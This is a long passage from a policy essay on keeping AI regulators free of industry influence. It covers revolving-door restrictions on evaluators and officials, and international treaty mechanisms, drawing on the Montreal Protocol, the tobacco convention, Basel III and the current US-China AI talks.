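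The large effect of monitoring is less impressive than it looks. Let *l* be how lenient an official is, *b* what each unit of leniency adds to her expected private income, and *γ* how fast the risk of getting caught grows. In simplified form, she chooses *l* to maximize

*bl* − ½*γl*²,

which gives *l* = *b*/*γ*. Doubling *γ* halves *l*, whatever the data show. The result follows mainly from the assumed cost formula, and the model doesn't tell an agency how to double *γ* in practice. Repeating a sample of evaluators' tests would be one way to try.

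Studies of state laws are mixed. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2012) compared states that restricted the later jobs of public utility commissioners, who set electricity prices, with states that did not. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the restrictions held down industrial prices for a time but had no effect on what households or shops paid. Commissioners also served shorter terms and had trouble finding private jobs, which may mean that abler people had stopped applying. Electricity prices depend on much besides commissioners' motives, so they are a noisy measure of capture.

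*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared state legislatures as 40 states adopted restrictions at different times. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years from 9.4 percent to about 4 percent. The paper also cites evidence that restrictions on officials who issue municipal bonds led to simpler bonds, which suggests that the banks selling them had lost some influence. The bond evidence is a better sign of reduced influence than a fall in registrations, because it concerns what officials decided.

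### Lobbying without registering

Federal law counts a person as a lobbyist only if she spends at least 20 percent of her time for a client on lobbying. A former official who lobbies one morning a week can stay under that limit and call herself a strategic adviser. The number of registered lobbyists can therefore fall even if former officials have as much influence as before.

The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics, found in 2013 that 46 percent of people who had been active lobbyists in 2011 but reported no lobbying in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Some had probably taken on different duties, and lobbyists have legitimate reasons to stop registering, so this figure doesn't measure evasion. But it does show that people who leave the register often stay in the business. A ban for AI officials should therefore cover paid advice on influencing the regulator,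 however few hours it takes.

### Moves between AI developers and governments

Several officials who worked on AI policy have joined AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left the government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to run its partnerships with national governments. Osborne had left office in 2016, so even a five-year cooling-off period would not have affected him.

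People have also moved from industry into government. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, before he became Trump's science adviser in 2025. Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz to a White House job on AI policy. In Britain, Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of the government's AI institute and later the prime minister's AI adviser.

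None of these moves shows that anyone made a decision in return for a job, and governments have good reason to want people who have seen how developers work. Cooling-off periods also don't address interests that officials hold while in office. David Sacks remained at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised Trump part-time on AI and cryptocurrency. The White House gave him waivers on the grounds that his remaining investments were too small to affect his judgment. Whether or not that was right, the relevant protections were disclosure and rules about selling assets.

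Britain's cooling-off rule for former ministers has no legal force. They may not lobby the government for two years after leaving office, and until 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised them on each new job. In October 2025 the committee published its advice to Rishi Sunak, who had become a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. He had been prime minister until July 2024, so only about nine months of his lobbying ban remained. In office he had hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up Britain's AI institute. The committee noted a concern that the companies might seem to gain unfair access and influence, and it told him not to lobby the government for them, advise them on government contracts or use privileged information. Sunak said he would not advise on British policy and would give his pay to charity.

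The government closed the committee the same month. It passed applications from former ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, and those from senior civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. It also said that former ministers who seriously broke the rules should repay their severance money. This is an improvement, because the old committee could only write a critical letter. But severance is three months of a ministerial salary, less than £20,000 for a cabinet minister, and a large AI company could easily make up the loss. The rules for former ministers still aren't law, and companies that hire them face no penalty.

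### Pay, paid leave and narrower bans

A long ban would make hiring harder for an AI regulator than for most agencies. Only a few hundred people may understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many are early in their careers. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a year away from the subject could cost them much more than the 3 percent in the model of federal regulators. The ban would then do more to discourage leniency, but it would also deter more people from taking the job.

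Fisman and colleagues found this kind of deterrence among politicians. After states adopted cooling-off laws, the number of new candidates per race fell by 0.14 from 0.92, and the share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31 percent. Moderates were especially likely to stay out. These numbers don't transfer to a regulator, because running for office differs from applying for a job. But the likely mechanism still applies, since people with good outside options give up the most.

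Higher pay would reduce the temptation to leave for industry without barring officials from doing so, but matching developers' salaries is expensive. Suppose a regulator employs 100 evaluators at $250,000 each, while developers would pay them $700,000. Matching those salaries would cost another $45 million a year. If 15 evaluators left for developers each year, paying each of them their old salary to stay out of the industry for six months would cost only about $1.9 million.

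Norway can bar departing ministers and some senior officials from taking a new job for up to six months and compensate them in the meantime. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had similarly put some staff in Britain under agreements that kept them from joining competitors for up to a year while it continued to pay them. A regulator can reasonably do the same with evaluators, paying them not to work for a company they have just tested. A levy on developers could cover the cost.

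A ban on particular matters restricts former officials even less. An evaluator who had tested a model could never represent its developer in a dispute over that model, but could otherwise work anywhere. However, the model might be obsolete before the evaluator found a new job, which would make the ban irrelevant. For AI, the "matter" would have to include later models built on the same one, or the developer's safety framework as a whole.

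The rule for American bank examiners is a better model. A federal examiner who had a leading role in supervising a bank may not work for that bank as a paid employee or consultant for one year after leaving the agency. An AI law could apply the same ban to evaluators and lawyers who had worked on a developer's case, and pay them for part of the year if they had no other job. They could still work for universities, insurers or another developer. The ban should depend on the work officials did rather than their salary, since a salary threshold would give them a reason to keep their pay just below it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also argues for restrictions that vary with the agency an official left and the new role.

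A ban on joining one developer can't stop an evaluator from being generous to all developers, as patent examiners were to firms near the one that hired them. Random assignment and repeated tests would have to address that bias. Private auditors have the same reason to please a future employer, so they need the same restriction as public evaluators. California's legislators dropped such a restriction from AB 1405.

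## International commitments that limit domestic politics

Congress, a state's voters or a new president can undo almost any restraint on AI without asking anyone abroad. A treaty gives other governments a reason to object, and sometimes a way to retaliate. It can also reassure legislators that companies won't move to a country with weaker rules.

### How a treaty can bind at home

A treaty can make a domestic policy harder to reverse in five main ways.

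| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | The legislature passes a statute to carry out the treaty, and the statute stays in force until someone repeals it | A later statute can override it |
| Cost of leaving | A country that leaves loses trade, money or cooperation | Many treaties give members little to lose |
| Reciprocity | Other countries stop complying if one does | One country's delay excuses everyone else's |
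| Foreign monitoring | Inspectors who don't depend on the local industry or legislature check compliance | The government has to let them in |
| Standing for domestic groups | Citizens can cite the treaty in court or in a campaign | Companies can cite treaties too |

In the United States, a treaty often has little effect without a statute. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that courts may not enforce a treaty as domestic law unless the treaty was meant to have that effect or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. If Congress later passes a conflicting statute, courts apply the statute. An AI treaty would therefore probably need a domestic law to bind developers, who could lobby against that law as they would against any other. But because of the treaty, foreign governments would notice if Congress weakened the law.

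Lobbying also affects what a treaty says. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiators as bargaining at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must approve the result. A government's "win-set", in his terms, is all the agreements that could win approval at home. Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

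Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many foreign inspections of AI data centers each must accept every year. The US Senate would approve up to six, and China insists on at least four, so they could agree on four, five or six. If developers persuade enough senators to reject anything above four, four becomes the only possible agreement. If the senators' limit falls to three, no agreement is possible. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents are always enough to defeat it.

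A government may also promise something in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In voluntary defection, the government chooses to break its word. Other governments may find it hard to tell which has happened, because a president who never wanted a restraint could blame Congress for rejecting it.

Foreign pressure can also help a domestic minority win. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of national income, Japan promised to try for 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to end price controls on domestic oil. Putnam found that officials in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but couldn't get it adopted on their own. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant, and American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to push them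 harder on oil imports. The governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

Officials who want a restraint on AI could use another government's demands in the same way. But Putnam concludes that foreign pressure would have failed at Bonn without strong domestic supporters. A treaty can therefore help a faction that is close to winning, but it's unlikely to help one with no allies in the government.

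### Binding successors and mobilizing citizens

After the Second World War, European governments let an international court judge how they treated their own citizens. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) argues that they gave up some sovereignty to reduce political uncertainty at home. New democracies such as Italy and West Germany wanted binding enforcement because they feared that a later government might turn authoritarian. Britain, whose democracy was more secure, had less to gain from binding enforcement and resisted it.

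A temporary majority protects an agency from its successors for the same reason, and Moravcsik extends this reasoning to trade and monetary policy. A government that supported an AI restraint but expected to lose the next election would have a similar motive to sign a treaty.

His archival evidence on postwar Europe is good, but later tests of the theory on more countries have been less convincing. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* objects that these tests examined decisions that didn't necessarily give an international body real authority to monitor governments. A government that joins a body without that authority does little to bind its successors.

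Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) argues that human rights treaties work mainly through people in the countries that ratify them. A treaty puts a subject on the government's agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court, and encourages citizens to organize around a promise their government has already made. Simmons found the greatest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor dictatorships, where people had both a reason to organize and some freedom to do it.

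*Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* reports that Simmons found a weakly significant improvement in measles vaccination after countries ratified the convention, but no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The article also notes that some governments ratify treaties they don't intend to keep, in order to join an organization or avoid criticism.

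Her theory also fits AI less well than human rights, because most people whom a restraint protects will never know that it protected them. Employees of AI developers, and parents who blame a chatbot for harming their child, would be more likely than the general public to use an AI treaty. The treaty would help them most if it gave them a right to sue or to see safety reports.

### What studies of treaties have found

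*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the quantitative research on treaties. It searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman divide treaties into six fields: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, and security. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, enforcement through penalties such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body was the only design choice with the potential to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

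In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. This may be because exporters who would lose customers if their government left a trade treaty can lobby it to stay. A restraint on AI needs a similar group to defend it, or a penalty that a government can't ignore.

The review also found more effect in smaller negotiations and in studies that measured results at signing rather than at later legal stages. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that when many countries negotiate by consensus, they weaken a treaty to satisfy everyone. If so, an agreement among the few countries that host leading developers may be a better start than a global one.

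We should not conclude that all the other treaties failed. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members often differed beforehand. The 53 treaties are also those that someone had studied quantitatively, out of more than 250,000 in existence.

Another limitation is that the researchers combined results by converting them to Z-statistics, each roughly an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut some harm by 2 percent with a standard error of 1 would get the same score as one that cut it by 20 percent with a standard error of 10. The meta-analysis therefore measures how clearly researchers detected an effect more than how large it was. Its finding on enforcement is a correlation across treaties, but it's still the best general evidence we have on treaty design.

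### The ozone treaty's two useful devices

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*, every United Nations member eventually joined, and countries phased out more than 99 percent of the production and consumption of these chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol made it costly for countries to stay out by restricting their trade with members. *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to stop importing the main controlled substances from non-members from January 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1993. Members also had to list products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members. They had to consider restricting imports of goods made with the substances but not containing them.

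These bans cost an outsider more as membership grew. A hypothetical country might earn $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators and have to spend $30 million a year to give up the chemicals. If treaty members buy a quarter of those refrigerators, staying out costs the country $25 million a year, so it probably won't join. If members buy half, staying out costs $50 million and it should join. Its own market is then closed to the remaining outsiders, which gives them a stronger reason to join.

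A non-member could keep trading if it submitted data showing that it fully complied with the controls and the members decided that it did. Changing what countries produced mattered more than formal membership. The bans applied to each substance separately, so a member that rejected the controls on a newly added chemical counted as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

The protocol's other useful device let members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), this takes four steps:

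1. Experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. The secretariat circulates a proposed change at least six months before a meeting.
3. Members try to agree by consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that the votes in favor include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
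4. The change binds every member, normally six months after formal notice.

If 90 developing countries and 60 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes to pass, including at least 46 from the developing countries and 31 from the others. If it passes, countries that voted against it still have to comply.

Members used this procedure to tighten the limits quickly. The 1987 text would have halved chlorofluorocarbon consumption in richer countries by the late 1990s. Later changes required those countries to cut consumption by 75 percent from 1994 and end nearly all of it from 1996. Adding a new chemical, however, still requires an amendment that each country ratifies.

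Congress linked this procedure to American law in 1990. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out if the protocol's schedule becomes faster. Foreign governments can therefore help trigger this requirement, and an American lobbyist can't stop it by persuading one domestic official. If a president withdrew from the protocol, the limits already in the Clean Air Act would remain until Congress changed them.

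Producers' interests also shifted, because DuPont and other large manufacturers expected to sell the replacements. The treaty's design therefore can't take all the credit.

An AI treaty could copy both devices. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that rejected the restraint, and they could vote to lower a threshold for training compute as developers learned to build equally capable models with less. But customs officers can inspect a shipment of refrigerators more easily than they can tell where a company trained the model behind an online service. Members could also vote to adopt a bad threshold, and a country that objected would have to follow it or leave the treaty.

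### Tobacco: a clause against industry influence

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry, in accordance with national law. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, make those meetings public, and refuse partnerships with the industry.

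Some governments put this into their own rules. In 2010 the Philippines limited its civil servants' contact with tobacco companies to what regulation required. But the phrase "in accordance with national law" leaves governments a lot of discretion, and the convention does not penalize governments that ignore the clause.

Most governments seem to have done less to implement the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control's (FCTC) clause on industry interference than its other clauses. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018) reviewed progress on 17 of the convention's articles and found that measures against industry interference were among the least implemented, while smoke-free laws and health warnings were among the most. The 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, compiled by civil society campaigners, covered 90 countries and found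 none free of interference. Its scores partly reflect the campaigners' own standards, but its findings are consistent with the review's.

The convention led to new laws. *The Legal Strength of International Health Instruments* reports that 80 percent of the convention's members adopted new tobacco laws or strengthened existing ones after ratifying. Some would have done so anyway, and countries that ratified may already have been more ready to act than those that didn't.

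Evidence on whether the WHO's tobacco convention reduced smoking is mixed. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019), by a team that included Hoffman and Poirier, compares cigarette consumption after the convention was adopted in 2003 with what earlier trends predicted, using data from 71 countries for 1970 to 2015. The team found no significant change in the global trend. Consumption fell faster than expected in richer countries but was higher than expected in poorer ones.

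One objection is that 2003 is too early a starting date, since no country had yet had time to carry out the convention. Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, instead compared smoking before and after each country ratified. They looked at smokers under 25 and quitters aged 45 to 59, the ages when policy is likely to affect starting and stopping. They found that ratification was associated with about 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more quitters over ten years.

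Both findings could be right. The 2024 study covered 170 countries but excluded China, which smokes a large share of the world's cigarettes and whose government owns the dominant tobacco company. Ratification may also have coincided with a government's own decision to act. The convention probably helped where governments were willing to use it, roughly as Simmons's theory would predict.

Researchers and campaigners have proposed similar clauses for other industries. *Complex Interventions for a Complex System?* reports a proposal for new treaties on unhealthy products, each with its own version of Article 5.3. An exact copy would work poorly for AI, because regulators need information from developers that they can't get elsewhere. A treaty could still require officials to publish a record of every meeting with a developer and forbid them to accept draft rules from developers in private. It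 should also specify what happens if a government doesn't comply, which Article 5.3 does not.

### When companies use international law

Philip Morris used investment treaties to attack tobacco laws. These treaties let a foreign company take a government to an arbitration tribunal, usually by claiming that a new law has unfairly damaged its investment. In 2010 the company challenged Uruguay for requiring health warnings to cover 80 percent of each cigarette pack and limiting each brand to a single version. The tribunal rejected the claims in July 2016 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs.

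The tobacco convention helped Uruguay win. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the convention "of paramount importance" in defending the law. Uruguay also had funding from Michael Bloomberg's foundation, which another small country might not have had.

After Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a subsidiary in Hong Kong so that it could sue under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. In December 2015, the tribunal refused to hear the case, calling the move an abuse of rights.

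A lawsuit that fails can still delay regulation in other countries. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait for the result of the challenges to Australia's plain tobacco packaging law before bringing in its own, which it passed only in 2016. An AI developer with data centers abroad could threaten similar claims against a country that restricted its models. To prevent this, governments can exclude AI safety laws from investment arbitration. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 2016 trade agreement, lets its members exclude tobacco controls this way.

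Trade agreements can also restrict what regulators may inspect. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, forbids the three governments to demand a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling its software. Regulators may still require access for a specific investigation or inspection, but a developer could argue that this exception doesn't cover a law requiring every model's code before release. In October 2023 the US trade representative withdrew support for similar rules at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress free to regulate. The trade agreement that Malaysia and the United States signed in October 2025 again included a promise not to demand source code as a condition of doing business.

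Trade threats can pressure regulators even without an international agreement. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December his trade office threatened to retaliate against European companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms, and named Mistral, a French AI developer, among the possible targets. The disputes mainly concerned taxes and online platforms, but a government considering strict AI rules would have reason to fear similar threats. The EU postponed most of its requirements for high-risk AI in 2026, though delays to its technical standards are enough to explain that.

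An international agreement could displace state laws in the United States. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The president had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle such claims by negotiation, and the Court held that California's law interfered with this policy, although Congress had not voted on the agreements. AI developers that fail to get Congress to pre-empt state laws might therefore ask a president for a weak international agreement and argue that stricter state laws conflict with it. To prevent this, an AI agreement should expressly allow stricter domestic laws. The Montreal Protocol has a similar clause, which allows its members to take stricter measures than it requires.

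### Bank capital and withdrawal without a vote

Promises between regulators are easier to abandon than treaties. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from major economies, agreed on the last parts of its Basel III capital standards in 2017. Its members promised to apply the standards, but the committee has no legal power to make them do so.

American regulators published their version in July 2023. It would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. The banks campaigned hard against it and ran television advertisements during football games. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, Michael Barr, announced a revised plan that would have cut the increase to about 9 percent for the biggest banks. Regulators didn't finish that version, and Trump's appointees started again in 2025.

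Other countries then delayed their rules too. In January 2025 Britain postponed its version to 2027 because it wanted to see what the United States would do. The EU postponed its new rules on trading risks until 2027 for a similar reason. Reciprocity helped the banks here, because a successful campaign in one country let banks elsewhere argue that they faced unfair competition. AI developers would have the same argument if one leading country delayed an agreed restraint.

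The banks' objections had some merit, since higher capital requirements can make some loans more expensive and the United States had gone beyond the agreed standard in places. But an international agreement that took regulators years to negotiate evidently did not protect the stricter version.

A US president can also withdraw from many treaties without Congress's approval. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but has no rule about who may end one. When President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed their case without deciding the question. Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties without asking the Senate.

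The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how little an international commitment may bind a government. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025. The latest withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. The agreement required a year's notice but imposed no trade penalty for leaving.

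In December 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on the law, and a president could argue that it is unconstitutional. A domestic statute that keeps an AI treaty's limits in force after withdrawal would be safer than this kind of ban.

### What existing AI agreements would cost to leave

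The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council members. It requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected.

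Most of the convention's duties leave governments a lot of discretion. A government must apply them to its own public bodies, but it may choose other measures to address risks from private companies. National security is largely exempt. Members report to one another, but no court can fine them, and a member can leave on a few months' notice. The convention could help someone whom a public agency's software has treated unfairly, but it doesn't limit what developers may train or release.

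China and the United States have promised even less in writing, though any deal between them would cover most of the leading developers. Their presidents agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They met again in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next round of talks due by November (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

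The White House announcement did not give a starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the announcement also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each government would share.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the channel and that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His statement was more specific than the September announcement, but sharing methods does not oblige either country to test anything.

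Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published in Chinese state media. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough, though China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

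The incident channel could still lead to a domestic rule. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California and New York already require some incident reports. If the US promised to warn China, supporters of a federal reporting duty would have a new argument for it, and developers would have a new argument for replacing the state rules with a single national one.

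Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could regain access to trade by complying with the controls. Chips are the obvious source of leverage for AI, but the United States isn't using them this way. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The chip restrictions don't offer China access in return for adopting a safety restraint, so they give it little reason to adopt one. They may also make other cooperation harder.

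The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has made a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues there, includes a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors somewhat smaller ones. Members would register large groups of AI chips, keep them in monitored facilities, accept inspections and ban some kinds of research.

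Training DeepSeek's V3 in 2024 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times that limit. The draft would stop developers from training models at a scale they had already passed, but would let people keep using existing models the coalition considered safe.

| Instrument | Duty to change domestic law | Outside monitoring | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, with wide choice over private companies | Reports to other members | Mainly reputation |
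| US-China dialogue | None published | None published | Mainly diplomatic goodwill |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Yes, including a ban on large training runs | Chip tracking and inspections | Potentially severe, including action by other members |

Only the draft superintelligence treaty would make it risky for a country to leave. Other members would know where a departing country kept its chips and could take "protective actions" if they thought it was preparing to build a banned system. This is a form of enforcement, the only design choice that Hoffman and colleagues found might improve treaties outside trade and finance. But a mistaken accusation could turn a dispute over data centers into a conflict between nuclear powers.

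Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. In Putnam's terms, no agreement this strict is in both the American and Chinese win-sets. A narrower treaty might require both countries to inspect the largest training runs and report serious incidents, and make access to each other's chips or markets depend on compliance. It would restrain developers less, but legislators could pass a domestic law to carry it out, and exporters who gained access would have a reason to defend it.
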